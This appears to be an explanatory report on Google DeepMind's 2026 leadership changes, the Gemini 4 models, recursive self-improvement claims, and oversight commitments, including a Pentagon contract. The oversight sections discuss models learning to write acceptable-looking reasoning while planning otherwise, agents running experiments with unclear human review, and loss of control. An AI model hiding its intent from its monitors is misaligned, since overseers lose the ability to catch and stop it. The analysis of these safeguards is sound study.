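Constantin argued that the reorganisation had moved Google's AI leadership from London to California. Three engineers at the lab gave Nolan the same interpretation. They also thought that losing Hassabis as chief executive, without a successor, meant losing some of the lab's independence. One of them called it a "small step" in a gradual trend.

Google disputed this. Its spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep its separate leadership and its research autonomy. Hassabis said he would work from the lab's new London offices.

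Google's reply is mostly about where people work, and it may be right about that, but the engineers were more concerned with who makes the decisions. By Google's account, the person with the final say now works in Mountain View and reports to Pichai, while the founder in London has become an adviser. Two people also told Reuters that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had announced at a staff meeting on 6 August that several non-technical teams would move from the lab into Google's corporate structure.

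The claim that power moved to California is therefore well supported for Gemini, although much of the move happened in 2025, when Kavukcuoglu relocated. London had never controlled the project alone, since Dean had led it from the start and Brain's half of the staff came from California. The evidence is weaker for the lab's other research, where Google's promise of autonomy had not yet been tested.

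### Gemini 4

Kavukcuoglu told staff in August that his main concern was the clearest path to delivering the Gemini roadmap. That autumn, Google released four Gemini 4 models, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which differ in how they balance speed against depth.

Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) dates the releases from 13 October to 18 November. The Cailian Press report *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) puts all four within about 50 days, so the first would have come out around the end of September. Either way, Google was releasing models much faster than before.

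Neon, the last of the four, is a mid-range model that Kavukcuoglu praised for its balance of price and performance. Cailian Press reported that the new models were strongly challenging Anthropic, the leader, on industry benchmarks. Three months earlier, Google's best released model had trailed models from at least five other companies, and its main weakness had been coding.

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in late November that Neon had set records for daily use in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding product. He would not give user numbers or market share, and said it was too early to draw conclusions. He said he still worked very closely with Hassabis, but that Hassabis's attention had moved away from large language models.

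In the August memos, Google named no new technical co-leads and nobody to lead pretraining or post-training. Hassabis referred only to "Koray, Josh, and the GDM leads". Josh is Josh Woodward, who took charge of the Gemini app in April 2025.

Much of the work on Gemini 4 had clearly begun before the reorganisation. Hassabis praised the model's progress in his memo of 5 August, and according to Nolan, Google had already said that the model was in training. The first release came only eight to ten weeks later. Engineers have to choose a large model's size and design before training it, so at least those decisions date from before August. Kavukcuoglu attributed the faster pace and the better models largely to recursive self-improvement, but Brin had reportedly been steering resources towards that for months.

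The reorganisation may have helped with the later stages, such as post-training and deciding when to release each model. But Gemini 4 is better evidence of how Kavukcuoglu had been running the project since 2025 than of what changed in August. Dean and Vinyals were still at Google when training began, so they probably deserve some of the credit.

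## What have Gemini's leaders said about scaling and risk?

Dean, Vinyals, Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu have all argued that Gemini can still improve a lot, and by 2026 they had come to expect AI systems to do part of the research themselves. They have said much less about risk. In The Transcript Desk's published transcript of their joint interview in May 2026, they predicted that Gemini would soon help build its successors, and nobody mentioned safety. Dean came closest by adding that this would happen "under the guidance of our researchers".

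### Vinyals on pretraining

Around the release of Gemini 2.0 in late 2024, Vinyals was cautious about scaling. The Decoder summarised his view that it was getting harder because training data was limited and each improvement took exponentially more effort. The Chinchilla formula shows why improvements take so much more data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β, the exponent on the amount of training text, at about 0.28, so halving the part of the error that depends on the amount of text takes about twelve times as much text. DeepMind was therefore looking at video and at synthetic data, which models generate themselves.

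Vinyals was far more confident a year later. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, he wrote on X that people were wrong to believe, as many did, that scaling was over. He said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, that he saw no limit ahead, and that post-training algorithms could still get much better. The post is good evidence that pretraining was still improving the models, but it doesn't explain why. Better pretraining can mean more computation, cleaner data or a better design, and he gave no figures for any of them.

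By May 2026 he thought language models had absorbed most of what people have written down. In an interview published as Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), he said that images and video hold another kind of knowledge, and that AI had not yet had its "GPT moment" there. He thought many people would have called today's models artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they had seen them seven years earlier, but that the models still lacked the ability to keep learning from experience. He cared more about training a model that could pick up new rules and adapt to new surroundings than one that excelled at mathematics or coding.

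Vinyals has said little publicly about risk. His most relevant remark, in the joint interview, was that evaluation is "incredibly hard". He was talking about measuring useful abilities, which is difficult because test questions leak into the training data and users disagree with the scores. But labs also use tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and those tests face the same difficulties.

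### Shazeer on learning from less

Shazeer's main complaint in May 2026 was that models learn inefficiently. He said a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model needs trillions to reach roughly similar abilities, so people learn about a thousand times more efficiently. Kavukcuoglu objected that evolution had already "pre-trained" people, and Shazeer replied that the source code was quite small.

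He is right about the size. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each, while a trillion words of text take up several terabytes. But a short program can be the result of a long search, so the size of the genome doesn't show how much of the learning happened in advance, through evolution.

A thousandfold gain would matter a lot either way. If it had the same effect as a thousand times more text, it would cut the data term in the Chinchilla formula to about a seventh. Kavukcuoglu was optimistic for a related reason. He said current models were not much bigger than those of three or four years earlier, yet the team kept fitting more ability into them. He took this as a sign that the models had spare capacity.

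On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Shazeer and Dean about a fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can keep up. Shazeer expected language models to solve much of the control problem themselves, because analysing a text is generally easier than writing one, so a model could check another model's output for danger. He also saw a business reason to work on safety, since it often limits what a company can deploy.

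The argument is plausible for a rude answer or a recipe for a poison. It is weaker for a long piece of code with a hidden flaw, because the flaw can be harder to find than to write. A checker trained on the same data as the writer may also have the same blind spots.

### Dean and the automated researcher

In the same conversation, Dean placed himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He argued that developers should shape how society uses AI instead of letting it take its own course. This position is reasonable but general, and it leaves open what Google should do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

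He has been more specific about what AI will be able to do. According to Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a summary of one of his talks, he thought agents were still limited but had a clear path to rapid improvement. They could practise in simulated environments through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. In May 2026 he predicted that models and agents would be producing significant components of Gemini within a year.

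Discovery Loop, the company that he and Vinyals left Google to found, takes this idea further. Its automated research system will first work on the company's own AI architectures, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Quoc Le thinks the system might discover "a different transformer architecture". The founders then want to work on problems such as better medicines and clean water. Vinod Khosla, one of their investors, told Wired that the AI is now the researcher rather than a tool people use to do research.

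Vinyals has said that models are not yet "super strong" at proposing new ideas. That matters because running thousands of experiments in parallel is only worth the computing power if enough of them test something worthwhile. Machine learning is still probably the best place to start, because an experiment can return a clear score within hours and a system can try many variations on a known design. Ideas that look poor in a small experiment and only work at large scale, or the reverse, are harder, and somebody still has to judge which ones to try in a big training run.

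### What did Kavukcuoglu measure?

Kavukcuoglu has made the strongest claim about automated research at Google. In an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November 2026, he attributed Gemini's recent gains and faster releases to progress in recursive self-improvement. He had sounded more modest ten days earlier, when he told Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that agents now controlled part of the lab's computing power and ran experiments for the next Gemini, but that full recursive self-improvement was still a long way off (episode listed by moon.fm, 2026, as *Gemini and the path to AGI with Koray Kavukcuoglu*).

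The two statements are compatible because the term has two meanings. Cai, in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, defined it as the point at which the technology can improve without human intervention. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes a weaker form, in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next models. Any lab whose engineers use coding agents has already begun this weaker form.

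He doesn't seem to have given any measurements. Google did not disclose how much of its computing power the agents control, or how much of the recent improvement came from automating research, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, found no figures for the agents' experiments in a summary of the podcast. Those experiments were for future models, so they can't show what made Gemini 4 better. A convincing test would compare similar research teams with and without agents, and count how many of their ideas ended up in the final model.

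Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon comes closest to a measurement. The News International reports that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (about 75%) rose from nearly 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

This is a big change in how engineers work, but research may have sped up much less than the coding did. If coding takes up a fraction f of a project and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

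$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If coding is half the work on a project and becomes ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would at most double its speed. Shazeer gave a more extreme example in May. He said tools designed for people would hold agents back, so they might spend 29 and a half days of a 30-day task waiting. An infinitely fast model would then save half a day.

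Google also has reasons to emphasise self-improvement. Brin had reportedly been pushing for it for months, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending, Efrati reported in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. Sekhon acknowledged that today's revenue could not justify the spending and warned of a possible "air pocket", according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. Alphabet alone planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Kavukcuoglu's claim may still be true, and agents very likely did save his engineers a lot of time, but how much they improved Gemini is not yet known.

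### What does "oversight" commit Google to?

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google would not completely give up human supervision, in order to prevent AI far more capable than people from getting out of control, according to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026). This is his clearest public statement about loss of control, but it commits Google to very little, since the company could meet it by having one person approve each big training run.

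On the podcast he described a more concrete safeguard. During training, Google DeepMind deliberately doesn't reward the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. If it did, a model could learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable while planning something else. Leaving the reasoning unrewarded gives people a better chance of seeing what an agent really intends and stopping it in time. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue in an essay for the lab's DeepMind Institute that readable reasoning lets people watch for scheming and deception, and that developers must try to preserve it.

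The safeguard depends on somebody reading the reasoning. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents choose experiments, manage budgets and carry out the work. Faisal adds that the account of the podcast does not specify which experiments the agents may run, what approvals they need or how often people review them. Reasoning that isn't rewarded can also leave out important information.

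Kavukcuoglu's idea of AGI makes this more concerning. He told Fry that no benchmark would show when AGI had arrived, and that it would begin when people trusted everyday products enough to leave decisions to them, as they do with colleagues. But people can trust a system they shouldn't. He gave the example of models that produce convincing pictures of collisions and flowing water without an exact understanding of the physics.

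The September 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published rules for severe risks, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Two of them concern AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

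Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant capability level, Google reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has made the risk manageable. In 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. This matters because an agent working on the next Gemini could do damage long before any customer sees it.

Taken at face value, Kavukcuoglu's claim to the Financial Times sounds a lot like the first level. If self-improvement explains why Gemini is advancing faster, Google should be able to say whether the acceleration is "substantial". The code figures don't show this, because they measure who writes the code, not how fast the models improve. They suggest that Google was well short of the second level in September, since people still had to step in repeatedly on most changes.

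Google judges its own safety cases. Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions, presumably including whether to hold back a model, so the person at the lab with the most authority to stop a release is also responsible for delivering it. Google did delay Gemini 3.5 Pro, but the reported reason was weak performance.

Google and five other companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, the White House said on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check whether Google follows its own framework, which would be an improvement. But the commitments are voluntary and give no one outside Google the legal power to stop a release.

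### The Pentagon contract

Google's staff have disagreed more openly about military use of AI than about the risk of losing control of it. In 2018, after protests over a defence contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and Manyika defended the new principles in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

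In April 2026, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, Nolan reported. More than 580 employees, including senior researchers at Google DeepMind, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

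The dispute is partly about who sets the limits. "Any lawful purpose" leaves those limits largely to the law, which changes and which governments interpret in their own favour. Google's contract did contain restrictions, but Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the lab, called them "meaningless weasel words". Google is probably also less able to spot misuse on a classified network than in its own products. On the other side, an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces use a lawful tool.

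Dean had already taken a public position on part of this. In February 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, he wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and has a chilling effect on free expression. Staff who opposed the contract therefore had some reason to hope for his support.

Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's AI safety team, tried to get it. He resigned in June, citing the contract as the trigger. In a public post, he described months of internal advocacy that had achieved nothing, including an attempt to enlist Dean as an ally. Nolan's article doesn't include Dean's side, so it is unclear whether he declined, or tried and failed. Dean had a lot of prestige as chief scientist, but he didn't run Google's defence business. There is even less on the public record about Kavukcuoglu,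 Vinyals and Shazeer on military use.

The contract also prompted some London staff to launch a union drive in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. Its spokesperson told Nolan the process was at an early stage and the company would keep negotiating in good faith.
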